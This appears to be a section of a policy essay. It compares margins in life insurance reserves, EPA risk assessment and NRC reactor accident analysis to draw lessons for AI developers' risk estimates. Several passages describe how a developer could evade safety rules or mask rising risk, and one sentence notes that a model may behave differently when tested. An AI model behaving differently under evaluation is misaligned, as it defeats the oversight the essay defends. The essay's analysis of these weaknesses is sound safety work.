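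The task force proposed removing all these margins, calculating a best-estimate reserve, and adding one margin to the total. It tentatively preferred to set that margin by the cost of capital, but gave a confidence level as an alternative. It also considered keeping the individual margins and using the total margin as a cap or floor, but rejected this as extra work for little benefit. If regulators wanted to keep some of the implicit margins, the insurer would have to reduce the new one to avoid double counting.

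The American Academy of Actuaries also described the advantages of individual margins. When each assumption has its own margin, actuaries and regulators can compare the assumption with experience as it emerges and judge whether the margin is still appropriate. Reviewers can also see fairly easily how uncertain the actuary thought each assumption was. A single margin on the total hides this, and if it proves too small, the insurer may not know whether it misjudged deaths, cancellations or expenses.

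An insurer can get this advantage without putting the margins into the reserve. It can record a best estimate and a range for every assumption, check each against experience, and add only one margin at the end. An AI developer could do the same with the success rate of its safeguards or the number of serious attempts at misuse.

### What the insurance regulators did

*Aggregate Margin Task Force* (Birdsall, Hines and Matson, 2013) reports that regulators had declined to adopt a single margin several years before the proposal. In 2011, the NAIC's study of VM-20's likely effects found that companies had trouble setting the margins and that many thought the total was too high. Actuaries proposed a single margin again in early 2012, but the regulators put off the question until they had adopted the manual. When Birdsall and Matson (2013) presented the task force's recommendation in August 2013,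 they said it would need detailed rules and a field test on real company data.

More than ten years later, NAIC's *Valuation Manual* (2023), the edition for January 2024, still required separate margins on death rates, both for a company's own experience and for the industry tables used alongside it. The manual sets these margins according to the quality of the company's data. Under one permitted method, a company whose data have a credibility score of 20% to 22% must raise its death rates for people under 46 by 20.4%, compared with 2.3% at a score of 99% or more.

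The regulators did remove one of the implicit margins on the task force's list. The 2024 edition of the manual lets insurers account for future improvements in death rates, which VM-20 had ruled out. Later revisions include a new framework for annuities (*Changes for 2026 Valuation Manual*) and the 2027 amendments, which an NAIC committee adopted in the summer of 2026 (NAIC, 2026).

Life insurers can add a margin to each assumption partly because the margins are small. Raising each of five multiplied assumptions by 10% makes the total 61% too high, which is expensive, but the reserve is still recognisable as an estimate of what the insurer will owe. The inputs to an AI risk estimate may be uncertain by a factor of five or more, and cautious choices for just four of them raised the estimate from a mean of 6.8 in 10,000 to 625 in 10,000.

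## Can cautious estimates make outcomes worse?

A developer that overstates a risk may hold back a useful model or spend too much on safeguards. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that overstating risks can also increase overall risk, because an agency that exaggerates some risks more than others will prioritize the wrong ones.

### Misordered priorities

In their example, substance A is truly twice as dangerous as substance B, but regulators exaggerate B's risk much more:

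| Substance | True risk | Overstated by a factor of | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 |

B now looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides and the agency bans B, farmers will switch to A and the risk will double. If the agency had overstated both risks tenfold, it would have alarmed people needlessly but still banned A, the more dangerous pesticide.

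It is hard to exaggerate all risks equally. The EPA used results from the most sensitive animals tested, so a chemical looked worse the more species scientists had tried it on. Exaggeration also tends to grow with uncertainty. In the debate over air bags, experts considered estimates of lives saved far apart if they differed by a factor of two, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. That leaves much more room for caution about carcinogens. New products are at a disadvantage too. Their makers have to prove them safe, and since nobody knows how widely people will use them, analysts can choose pessimistic figures. The agency may never assess the older products they would replace.

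Nichols and Zeckhauser cite John Morrall's review, which found that US rules against cancer tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules did. They concluded that the government was spending too much on carcinogens compared with other hazards. Exaggerated estimates are only one possible reason, though, because Congress had also passed some unusually strict cancer laws.

### Lead and benzene

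In 1985 the EPA cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.10 grams to 0.50, and then to 0.10 from January 1986. The agency estimated that the cut would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood by 150,000. The cut might also prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and strokes among middle-aged men. The benefits were worth at least three times the costs.

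Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead by processing petrol in a way that creates more benzene, which causes leukaemia. The worry was reasonable, but the EPA had estimated the two risks very differently. For benzene, it took cancer rates among workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million and assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had documented at or near current levels. Its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because that group had the best data. The EPA also chose not to rely on the blood pressure evidence behind the estimate of 5,000 deaths until other scientists had had more time to review it (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, 1985).

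An official looking at the two figures would therefore have compared an upper bound for benzene with something close to a lower bound for lead. Nichols, who had worked on the EPA's analysis, and Zeckhauser thought this mismatch might have blocked the rule. It did not, partly because even the exaggerated benzene risk was small, at fewer than four cases a year from service stations.

The other reason was that the critics were probably wrong about the direction of the effect. Many drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded, which ruined the catalytic converters that clean the exhaust. With less lead in petrol, more converters would survive and destroy benzene and other pollutants. Refiners would also shift benzene from leaded to unleaded petrol, which mostly went into cars with converters. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that benzene emissions would fall by about 18,000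 tons in 1986 if drivers stopped using the wrong fuel. About a third of that reduction would come from the shift between fuels. On the EPA's upper-bound figure, the rule would prevent about four cases of leukaemia that year.

The case shows how unequal caution could cause harm, but none occurred because the gap between the risks was so wide that exaggerating one of them made no difference. The exaggeration would have been more dangerous if the risks had been closer in size. To find out that emissions were going to fall, the analysts had to study what refiners and drivers would do, since they could not have learned this from a better estimate of how strongly benzene causes cancer.

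### Comparing AI risks

An AI developer can misorder its risks in the same ways. Suppose it has good data on cyber-attacks and reports its mean estimate, but has little data on biological weapons and reports a worst case. If it divides its safety staff according to those figures, it may assign too many to biology. Taking the worst result from a set of tests causes a similar problem. If the scores vary only by chance, the highest of four will on average be about one standard deviation too high, and the highest of twenty almost two. The risk that the developer has tested most thoroughly will then look worse for that reason alone. (Using the highest score makes more sense where the main worry is that most tests fail to draw out what the model can do.)

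Finkel accepted in his National Academies appendix that caution can distort priorities. To address this, he proposed making the level of caution explicit and roughly constant, and also producing central estimates for ranking risks.

Applying the same level of conservatism to every risk can still distort comparisons between them. Two risks can have the same mean even if the 95th percentile is twice the median for one and ten times the median for the other. If both follow lognormal distributions, the 95th percentile is 1.8 times the mean for the first risk and 3.8 times for the second. An analyst who reports the 95th percentile for both will make the second look about twice as dangerous, though the expected harm is the same. Finkel warned that no single ranking is correct, since means can put two risks in one order and upper bounds in the other. But if the harms are equally severe and a given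 effort would remove the same share of either risk, working on the one with the higher mean prevents more harm on average. Ranking risks by his central estimates would have this advantage only if those estimates were means.

The pesticide example also applies to a choice between releasing a new model and leaving an older one in use. Suppose the older model has a true yearly risk of 2 in 10,000, partly because people have found ways around its safeguards, and its developer reports 4 in 10,000. The new model has better safeguards and a true yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, but because it has no record of use, the developer assumes the worst and reports 10 in 10,000. Based on the reported figures, the developer keeps the older model, which exposes the public to twice the risk of the new one.

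This argument only works if the new model would replace the old one. If both stay in use, the total risk is about 3 in 10,000, and people may misuse a more capable model in ways the old one could not support. The 1 in 10,000 estimate must also include the chance of unpleasant surprises, which is larger for a new system. A short delay also adds little risk. One more month with the old model adds about 1 in 120,000, which the developer might easily offset by testing the new one properly.

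Developers have an interest in claiming that a release will displace something worse, such as a careless competitor's model. If they rely on this claim in a safety case, they should estimate the alternative's risk with the same care and level of caution as the release's, and give evidence that users would switch.

### Reserves that insurers moved out of sight

When a rule demands expensive caution, people look for ways around it. American life insurance has the best-documented example.

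A term life policy pays out if the customer dies within a set period, often 20 years. The customer usually pays the same premium every year although the risk of death rises with age, so the insurer has to hold part of the early premiums in reserve. In the 1990s some insurers found a way to reserve less. Harrington (2015) explains in *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance* that they could charge a low premium but keep the right to raise it later, then calculate the reserve as though they would charge the maximum. State regulators responded through the NAIC with Regulation XXX, adopted in 2000. In 2003 Guideline AXXX did much the same for universal life policies, which are more flexible, when the insurer guaranteed that cover would continue.

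These rules forced insurers to hold much larger reserves. According to NAIC's *Term and Universal Life Insurance Reserve Financing Model Regulation (#787)*, insurers complained that the required reserves were often two to three times the economic reserve, which is what a company expects to pay on current assumptions. Even Benjamin Lawsky, New York's insurance regulator and a fierce critic of the industry's response, did not dispute that some of the reserves were conservative compared with past claims. In 2014 he announced a 30% to 35% cut in reserves for new term policies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Lawsky renews battle over PBR* (2014). An insurance official told ThinkAdvisor that there was less agreement about how excessive the reserves for universal life were.

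By then insurers had found their own solution, the captive reinsurer. A reinsurer takes over obligations from other insurers, and a captive belongs to the same group as the company it reinsures. Suppose an insurer has to reserve $250 million for policies on which it expects to pay $100 million. It passes the policies to its captive along with $100 million of assets. The captive gets a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to provide the other $150 million if needed. The insurer can now treat the full $250 million as covered without finding the extra $150 million itself.

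Whether this is safe depends largely on who would bear the loss. If the bank would bear it, the group has bought real protection. But under some deals the bank can reclaim the money from the group's parent company, so the group is in effect guaranteeing itself.

South Carolina passed a law allowing captives of this kind in 2002, and other states followed, competing for jobs and tax revenue. Vermont required a captive to have only $250,000 of its own capital. A captive's accounts were confidential, even from regulators in other states.

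In *Shadow Insurance* (2013, revised 2016), Koijen and Yogo used insurers' filings to track the growth in obligations that life insurers had passed to affiliated companies with no credit rating and lighter regulation. The total rose from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers that used these arrangements had about half the market, and by 2012 they were passing on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

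In June 2013, New York's regulator published its own investigation, which found at least $48 billion of such deals among insurers based in the state and their affiliates, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers’ Use of ‘Shadow Insurance’ Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013). For $38 billion of this, the insurers' annual statements did not disclose that the parent company guaranteed the debt. The regulator examined 80 insurers and criticised 17, but its report gave no example of a customer whose claim went unpaid, according to Associated Press' *New York faults 17 life insurers for shifting risk* (2013).

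### Were the reserves or the captives to blame?

Lawsky thought the captives were the danger. They made insurers look better protected without any new capital, and the original insurer still had to pay if the captive could not. He wanted to restrict captives and keep reserve formulas that regulators could police, with small corrections where the evidence was strong. He opposed letting insurers calculate reserves with their own models. One of his reasons, reported in Insurance Journal (2013), was that only five of the sixteen main sellers of universal life increased their reserves after regulators agreed new rules meant to strengthen them.

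In a study funded by the life insurers' trade association, Harrington defended the captives as a cheaper way to meet a requirement he considered excessive. He pointed out that the insurer's and the captive's regulators both had to approve each deal, and that most insurers with captives had high credit ratings.

Koijen and Yogo estimated that without these arrangements, the average company using them would have charged about 10% more for life insurance, and the market would have been 7% smaller. They also estimated that if the captives had no capital of their own when measured by the stricter rules for ordinary insurers, the average user's ten-year chance of default was 3.5 times as high as it appeared. They could not tell whether captives merely offset inefficient rules or added to expected losses.

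The excessive reserves make this hard to resolve. In 2014, eight captives in Iowa had combined capital of minus $2.7 billion under the stricter rules, but those rules measure obligations by the same reserves that insurers called inflated. The captive in the example above would show a shortfall of $150 million if the letter of credit did not count, even though it had enough to pay the claims it expected. Because the required figure mixed an estimate with a hidden margin, a negative balance could mean either that a captive was in danger or that the requirement was too high.

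Regulators eventually set different asset requirements for two parts of the official reserve. Under Guideline 48, which the NAIC first put into effect in January 2015, actuaries use a standard method to calculate an economic reserve plus a margin. High-quality assets must back that amount even when a captive holds it, but weaker assets may back the rest of the official reserve. By August 2025, 42 states and other jurisdictions had adopted a regulation based on the guideline, and nine more relied on the guideline itself. The NAIC also expected the newer reserving method, which depends more on each company's own experience, to reduce the need for captives.

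Insurers also moved obligations to affiliated reinsurers for reasons besides excessive reserves, including lower taxes. The annuity obligations they moved rose from $91 billion in 2007 to $197 billion in 2012, although Regulation XXX and Guideline AXXX do not cover annuities, which pay customers a regular income. Avoidance also continued after the reforms. *US life insurers brace for new NAIC tests on offshore reserves* (Araullo, 2025) reports that the NAIC adopted a further guideline in 2025 to test reserves when insurers pass obligations offshore. Regulators feared that some deals were materially reducing reserves, according to *Similar memorandum requirements under AG 55* (Fridman and Sayre, 2025).

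So Lawsky was right that insurers will look for weak points under any rule, and that regulators have to fix them. But how much an insurer gains by avoiding a requirement depends on how far the requirement exceeds what the insurer believes it needs. If the requirement in the example were $115 million instead of $250 million, a captive would save the insurer only a tenth as much, and might not be worth the legal and banking fees.

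An AI developer that believed a padded estimate was blocking a safe model could try to avoid the rules in similar ways. It could use the model only inside the company, describe a new model as an update to an old one, or release it through a partner under looser rules. There is no figure for AI comparable to the $364 billion, so the size of this danger is unknown. A regulator could reduce it by applying the same safety requirements to internal use and to partners, as Guideline 48 did for captives, and by keeping the margin no larger than it can justify.

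### Discounting inflated warnings

People who know a number is exaggerated may correct for it themselves. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to discount the estimates of assessors who "always cry wolf" and to rely more on what was affordable or politically convenient. They argued this from common sense and did not test it.

Readers who correct for overstated risks seldom know how much to take off. An official who has learned that risk estimates are usually ten times too high might divide every figure by ten. A risk that the assessor overstated tenfold then comes out right, but one overstated only twofold ends up five times too low. If an assessor reports an honest mean, the official will treat the risk as a tenth of its true size, which gives honest assessors a reason to start exaggerating too.

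Finkel answered that the caution should be described accurately. He criticised the EPA for calling its figures 95th percentiles when they combined several 95th-percentile inputs with others that were not cautious. He also objected that it routinely said a risk could be as low as zero, even where little evidence supported that, which invites readers to dismiss the estimate. He compared risk assessment to military intelligence, where few people demand a best estimate of the chance of an attack instead of a reasonable upper limit. The comparison only partly supports him, because a high percentile may suit a defence ministry deciding how large a force to keep, but not one deciding which of two borders to defend.

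Defenders of caution have a better reply, which is that false alarms may do far less harm than a missed catastrophe. In the earlier release example, the benefit was $50 million and the harm was $100 billion, so the threshold was a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. A developer that holds back 2,000 models just over that threshold will, on average, prevent one catastrophe and raise 1,999 false alarms. Critics would be mistaken to conclude from this count that the developer exaggerates, because even well-calibrated warnings about rare disasters nearly always turn out to be false.

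This justifies a low threshold for acting, but not an inflated estimate. If the developer multiplies its estimates by ten and keeps the same threshold, it will also hold back models with a true risk of 1 in 20,000. Each of those decisions costs $50 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. The extra warnings may also make boards less likely to act on serious ones. If ten models each have a true risk of 1 in 200, holding them all back would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. A board that has tired of inflated warnings and holds back only five of them would prevent $2.5 billion less. Nobody has measured how quickly boards or regulators tire of AI warnings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

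### Margins that hide bad news

An insurer can delay reporting losses by drawing on a hidden margin in its reserve. If the reserve is $30 million above the best estimate, unknown to outsiders, and claims exceed that estimate by $10 million a year, the managers can report for three years that everything is on target. The accounts then deteriorate suddenly in the fourth year, even though claims have exceeded the estimate since the first.

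An AI developer could do the same, perhaps without meaning to. In this invented example, it relaxes its pessimistic assumptions a little with each model:

| Model | Best estimate of yearly risk | Hidden caution | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10,000 | Factor of 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second | 2 in 10,000 | Factor of 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Third | 5 in 10,000 | Factor of 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
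| Fourth | 10 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 1,000 |

The reported risk never changes, while the best estimate rises tenfold. The developer could defend each change on the grounds that better evidence had made the old assumption unnecessary. (Engineers who simulate nuclear accidents know a related problem, in which pessimistic assumptions hide physical effects.)

There is little direct evidence of smoothing in the captive case. Koijen and Yogo suggest it as one possible explanation for the growth in annuity deals during the financial crisis, but they do not show that managers intended it. Market swings had raised the official reserves for some annuities, and insurers could offset the increase by moving obligations to an affiliate with different accounting rules.

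Managers can smooth results only if they control the margin. The best argument for Lawsky's formulas is that managers cannot quietly relax an assumption the regulator has fixed. According to ProgramBusiness' *Life Insurance Shift Worries New York Regulator*, Lawsky warned that reserves based on companies' own models would give managers a tool for handling pressure from stockholders. Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Thomas Leonardi, disagreed in InvestmentNews' *Life insurers strike back at regulator's claim on cash reserves*, saying that regulators can order a company to change unreasonable assumptions and recalculate its reserves.

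Leonardi's answer depends on the regulator being able to see and judge the assumptions. State insurance regulators have actuaries, and long records of deaths to check the assumptions against. An AI regulator has much less to judge them by, so it would do better to require the best estimate and the margin as separate figures for every model. Anyone could then see the best estimate in the table above rising from the second model onwards, well before the margin ran out.

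## What happened when nuclear regulators accepted best estimates with stated uncertainty?

In 1974 the US government began to require deliberately cautious models for calculating how hot a reactor's fuel would get in a serious accident. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to accept realistic models as well, provided that operators estimated the uncertainty and allowed for it. The temperature limit stayed the same, so the change is a fairly clean example of a regulator moving caution out of the estimate and into the decision rule.

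### The accident and the limit

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water faster than its normal systems can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off decay heat, so emergency systems have to flood the core with water. The fuel sits inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which produces more heat and leaves the metal brittle. If the tubes then shatter, water may not reach all the fuel.

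The current US rule, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Operators have to show that they meet this limit for breaks of many sizes, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), regulators developed the temperature limit as a surrogate for keeping the core in a shape that water can cool. AI capability thresholds are a similar surrogate for risk.

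### Caution by prescription

The 1974 rule prescribed the cautious models in an appendix. By the NRC's count it describes about 40 required or acceptable features. These are some of the assumptions in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*:

| Subject | What the operator has to assume |
|---|---|
| Power before the accident | 2% above the licensed level, unless the operator shows that its instruments are more accurate |
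| Decay heat from fission products | 20% above the values in a 1971 draft standard |
| Reaction between cladding and steam | The steam never runs short |
| Emergency water that arrives while steam may still sweep it out of the break | All of it is lost |
| Cladding that has dried out | Water cannot wet it again until the core starts to reflood, even if the calculated conditions would allow it |
| Slow reflooding | Only steam cools the fuel |
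| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

The assumptions about power and decay heat alone make the decay heat about 22% too high (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224).

Kessler and Fader (1977) compared these assumptions with a realistic calculation for a reactor made by Combustion Engineering. They chose a power level at which the Appendix K model gave a temperature of about 2,200°F. Their "best-judgment" model gave a temperature 980°F lower, at which the cladding would neither oxidise nor burst. However, they also dropped the assumption that the largest pipe breaks clean through, and assumed that all the emergency equipment worked. Those changes make the accident milder, so the 980°F difference overstates the conservatism of the physics assumptions.

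After more than a decade of experiments, the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that Appendix K had served the public well in 1974, when nobody was sure how emergency cooling would perform, but that its margins were now known to be very large. Operators could keep using Appendix K, or they could use a realistic model, compare it with experiments, and show with a "high level of probability" that the accident would not exceed the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough.

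NRC Commissioner Asselstine asked whether the rule should require an explicit margin on top of the allowance for uncertainty. The NRC decided against it because a further margin would conflict with the aim of a realistic evaluation, and most commenters thought the allowance was already conservative.

### How the method works

Engineers call the new approach "best estimate plus uncertainty". The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes it in a safety guide that replaced a 2009 edition. A typical analysis goes like this:

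1. Experts rank the physical phenomena that matter most in the accident, such as how quickly steam carries heat away from the cladding.
2. Analysts check the computer model against experiments, many of them on scaled-down equipment, and measure how far its predictions are off.
3. They give each important input a range and a probability distribution, based on experiments or plant records. If they don't have enough data for a distribution, they use a cautious value.
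4. They run the model many times, drawing every input at random from its distribution each time.
5. They compare a high percentile of the results with the limit.

The usual standard, according to the IAEA, is at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results meet the limit. Each run of a detailed reactor model can take a lot of computation, so analysts want to know the smallest number of runs needed to reach that confidence.

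Let T be the true 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible results fall below. One random run has a 95% chance of falling below T, so the chance that n independent runs all fall below it is 0.95^n. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. After 59 runs, the analyst can therefore be more than 95% confident that the hottest run is above T. If the hottest run is above T but below 2,200°F, T must also be below 2,200°F.

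The number 59 does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the distribution. Engineers call this approach Wilks's method, after the statistician Samuel Wilks.

Using the hottest run is often stricter than it sounds. The hottest run falls, on average, at about the 98th percentile of possible results, and a plant where only 1% of possible results exceed the limit would fail the test 45% of the time. An analyst who runs the model 93 times can use the second-hottest result instead, which reduces the influence of a single extreme run.

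The rule also works only if the analyst runs the test once. If 5% of possible results exceed the limit, a set of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of including none of them. An analyst who tries ten new sets and reports the best has a 39% chance of getting at least one set with no result above the limit. An AI developer using this kind of test should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report them all.

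The 95% confidence accounts only for random sampling error. If the input distributions are too narrow, the calculated percentile will be wrong even after 59,000 runs. For this reason, the IAEA calls the choice of inputs and distributions crucial. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, who took part in an international comparison of these methods, considered them mature enough for licensing but found that the quality of the results depended on the users' skill and experience.

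### The caution that remained

A best estimate in nuclear licensing still comes with a good deal of caution. The IAEA distinguishes four approaches:

| Approach | Computer model | Availability of safety equipment | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| Combined | Best estimate | Cautious | Cautious |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Best estimate | Cautious | Best estimate, with some unfavourable values |
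| Realistic | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |

It classes all but the last as conservative. Under best estimate plus uncertainty, analysts still usually assume that some safety equipment has failed. They also compare a high percentile of the calculated results, not the mean, with a limit that has its own margin. The NRC relied on the caution in the limits and the uncertainty allowance when it argued the public would still be safe.

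The 95% also applies only once the accident has happened. If a large break occurred once in 100,000 reactor-years (an invented figure) and the cladding exceeded the limit in 5% of such breaks, the limit would be exceeded this way once in 2 million reactor-years. An AI developer that compared the 95th percentile of its overall yearly risk with a threshold would be using the same percentile for a different purpose, and would have to set the threshold accordingly.

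### What operators gained, and what they spent

Lower calculated temperatures allowed operators to run their reactors at higher power. The NRC expected total power to rise by no more than about 5%, because other equipment would prevent larger increases. It estimated that a 5% increase would save $18 million to $127 million per plant in replacement energy costs. Other plants could save several million dollars a year on fuel and operations. Operators could also arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons hit the wall of the reactor vessel, which reduces the risk that the vessel cracks when cold water enters it.

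In 2000 the NRC also relaxed the fixed 2% allowance for errors in measuring power. In *Final Rule*, Travers (2000) expected this to allow small, cost-effective power increases. For example, an operator whose instruments are accurate to within 0.5% can raise power by about 1.5% while its accident analysis still starts from the same power level. With a fixed allowance, the operator would have had no reason to buy better instruments.

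One commenter on the 1988 rule objected that its only purpose was to save money and that there was "nothing wrong with large conservatisms". The NRC replied that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink as it does, and that operators could better spend the money on improving safety elsewhere. It believed these safety benefits were substantial but admitted they were hard to quantify, and the rule did not require operators to spend their savings on safety.

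The commenter was right that operators would use up some of the margin. The NRC acknowledged that plants raising their power would run closer to 2,200°F and would have up to 5% more fission products to release in a meltdown. Operators might also be able to justify smaller emergency systems. The NRC judged the added risk negligible, and noted that large breaks are so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. For the same reason, the new method cannot have made the public much safer from this accident. The 1988 change is good evidence that a regulator can give up hidden caution with little added risk when it has good experiments and the accident is very rare, but it is not good evidence that realistic estimates make plants safer.

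Removing hidden margins can also remove protection against errors that nobody has found yet. Appendix K originally listed the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation as an acceptable formula for calculating how fast heat leaves the cladding. Later research showed that it could overstate the cooling. The NRC let operators keep it in models it had already approved because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. But once changes to a model lowered its calculated temperature by 50°F or more, the operator had to stop using the formula wherever it overstated the cooling. The NRC could set this condition only because researchers had found the error.

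The limit itself may also be wrong. The NRC proposed new criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) because research had found further ways for cladding to become brittle. Mark Leyse challenged the rules using data from experiments on bundles of fuel rods, but the NRC denied his petitions, as it explained in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. The 2,200°F limit was still in force in July 2026. A more accurate temperature calculation does not correct a wrong limit, and a plant running close to the limit has less margin for such an error.

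### How caution can hide the physics

The IAEA now advises against the fully conservative approach in most cases, partly because cautious assumptions can give a false picture of an accident. They can cancel each other out, and an assumption that is cautious early in an accident can be optimistic later. They can also predict a sequence of events that could not happen, or hide a phenomenon altogether.

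For example, Appendix K does not let the model rewet dried-out cladding early in the accident, even if the calculated temperature and flow indicate that this would occur. The output then shows the fuel staying hot for longer than it would, which may mislead engineers about the timing of later events when they design equipment or write instructions for operators. The NRC gave this as one of its reasons for the 1988 change, warning that the old methods might lead to "less than optimal" designs and procedures.

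Sometimes nobody knows in advance which assumption is cautious. High pressure in the containment building is the cautious assumption when checking whether the building will hold, but low pressure is cautious when checking whether water will reflood the core. For the reflood calculation, Appendix K therefore requires the analyst to include every system that reduces the pressure. For the main coolant pumps, the analyst has to find out whether locked or freely turning rotors give the higher temperature. The IAEA recommends varying the inputs to check such choices, and adding a best-estimate calculation with uncertainties for at least the most important scenarios.

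Focusing on the worst case can also distract from more likely ones. Large breaks are usually harder for emergency cooling to handle, but small breaks are more likely. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped through a stuck valve, the NRC's action plan called for more realistic models of small breaks.

British nuclear operators have had practical problems with too much caution. Their guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), warns that overestimating accident risk can lead to extra inspections whose benefit doesn't justify the radiation dose to maintenance workers. It can also delay the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. But the guide still calls for caution near a "cliff edge", where a small change in conditions has a large effect. For example, a radioactive liquid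 may be harmless at its average activity but heat itself up at the top of its range, so an analyst who used only the average would miss a whole class of accidents.

An AI developer could hide important effects in the same way by assuming that all its safeguards fail at once. Its risk estimate would be high, but it would not learn how long an attacker would need, whether its staff would notice in time, or which safeguard to improve first.

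### The dispute over fire

The calculations so far deal with one accident at a time. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how often each possible chain of failures would damage the core and add up the results. In *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the NRC asked for these assessments to be "as realistic as practicable". It wanted to use them to remove unnecessary caution from its rules and, where appropriate, to support new requirements. It also kept its policy of defence in depth, under which safety must never depend on a single barrier or system.

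One commenter thought the draft policy leaned towards using risk assessments to deregulate, while another worried that the assessments could add another layer of regulation. The NRC pointed out that risk assessments often expose existing uncertainty rather than create it, since the older rules had also rested on gaps in knowledge. It cited its existing policy of using mean risks to weigh costs and benefits, the same measure that Nichols and Zeckhauser favoured for carcinogens.

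Fire turned out to be the hardest hazard to assess realistically. In *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment), Siu, Coyne and colleagues reviewed estimates that operators of 20 reactors submitted between 2008 and 2013. On average, fire accounted for about 70% of the estimated frequency of core damage. Many people in the industry thought the prescribed methods exaggerated the fire risk. If the fire estimates were three times too high and the others were right, fire's true share would be about 44%.

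Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, tested this at three US plants by replacing one assumption at a time with a less cautious one. The table gives the resulting fall in the estimated frequency of core damage from fire:

| Assumption they replaced | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires start as often as the older data suggest | 21% | 25% | 21% |
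| Electrical cabinets burn with the prescribed heat | 69% | 72% | 34% |
| Fires can keep growing despite the response of the crew | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| The standard treatment applies to all electrical cabinets | 65% | 8% | 12% |

The assumption about fire growth hardly mattered at two of the plants but accounted for almost two-thirds of the fire risk at the third, so no single factor could correct the estimates for all three.

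Saunders and Burns were industry consultants, and their firm had developed the alternative treatment of electrical cabinets, which the NRC did not endorse. Their lower figures show how sensitive the estimates are, but they do not establish which figures are right. The NRC also declined to endorse lower heat figures for cabinets until it had done more fire tests. Tests do not always favour the industry. Earlier guidance had halved the estimated chance of certain electrical faults in circuits with one kind of transformer, but joint tests by the NRC and the industry did not support the reduction.

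Siu and colleagues, who worked for the NRC, compared the operators' estimates of fire risk with experience. No fire had damaged a US reactor core, so they used near misses, each weighted by the chance that it could have damaged the core. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama counted for 0.20, and all the others together for about 0.001. With Browns Ferry included, the average risk was somewhat higher than the operators' estimates. Without it, the risk was much lower. They thought the lower result was probably closer to the truth, because plants had greatly improved their fire protection since 1975. They found mild support for the view that the operators' estimates were too high but could not say by how much.

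Almost twenty years after the NRC asked for realistic risk estimates, its staff could not tell how conservative the largest part of many estimates was. Analysts need data to produce realistic figures, even when a regulator demands them.

### What AI developers lack

Reactor engineers could replace conservative assumptions with best estimates and measured uncertainty because they had experiments. Researchers tested whether emergency cooling water would reach the core or escape through the break, first in small vessels and then at full scale to find out how much size mattered. The first full-scale test showed a larger safety margin than the small tests had suggested. AI developers can test parts of a route to harm, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory tasks, but they cannot run a small version of a whole catastrophe and measure how the result changes with scale.

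AI developers also have no validated model for putting the parts together. Water and zirconium behave the same way from one test to the next, but attackers adapt, new AI models replace old ones, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The largest pipe in a reactor limits the size of a break, whereas nobody can name the largest possible misuse of an AI system. A developer could already draw 59 random samples from its risk model, but the 95% confidence would apply only to the sampling, and it is unclear whether anyone can measure the rest of the uncertainty.

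Regulators would also need their own models. The NRC built one to check what operators submitted. Over twenty years, it had found that independent analysis was the most effective way to review a new method.

The IAEA still accepts the fully conservative approach where scientific knowledge and experiments are limited, as they are for most catastrophic risks from AI. On that reasoning, AI developers should for now take a more conservative approach than reactor operators do. They should also run a best-estimate calculation, as the IAEA recommends for important scenarios, to see what the conservative one may obscure.

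One of the NRC's rules would work for AI even without a validated model. Operators must report within 30 days any error or change that moves the calculated temperature by more than 50°F in either direction. The sizes of the errors are added regardless of direction, so errors of +40°F and −40°F count as 80°F. Some operators had wanted to report only errors that made the accident look milder than it would be. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction is reason to doubt the whole model. Similarly, an AI developer might learn that its safeguards stop half as many attacks as it thought, but also that there are far fewer attackers. Its risk estimate might barely change, but it would have good reason to trust that estimate less.

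## How often do best estimates turn out too optimistic?

A best estimate is unbiased by definition, but the figure a company calls its best estimate may be heavily biased. AI developers mostly estimate the risk of their own products, and a lot of money depends on the result. Unlike reactor operators, they have little data to check their estimates against. If those estimates are usually too low, adding a margin may bring them closer to the truth. This is the best argument for margins, and it holds even if everyone involved is honest.

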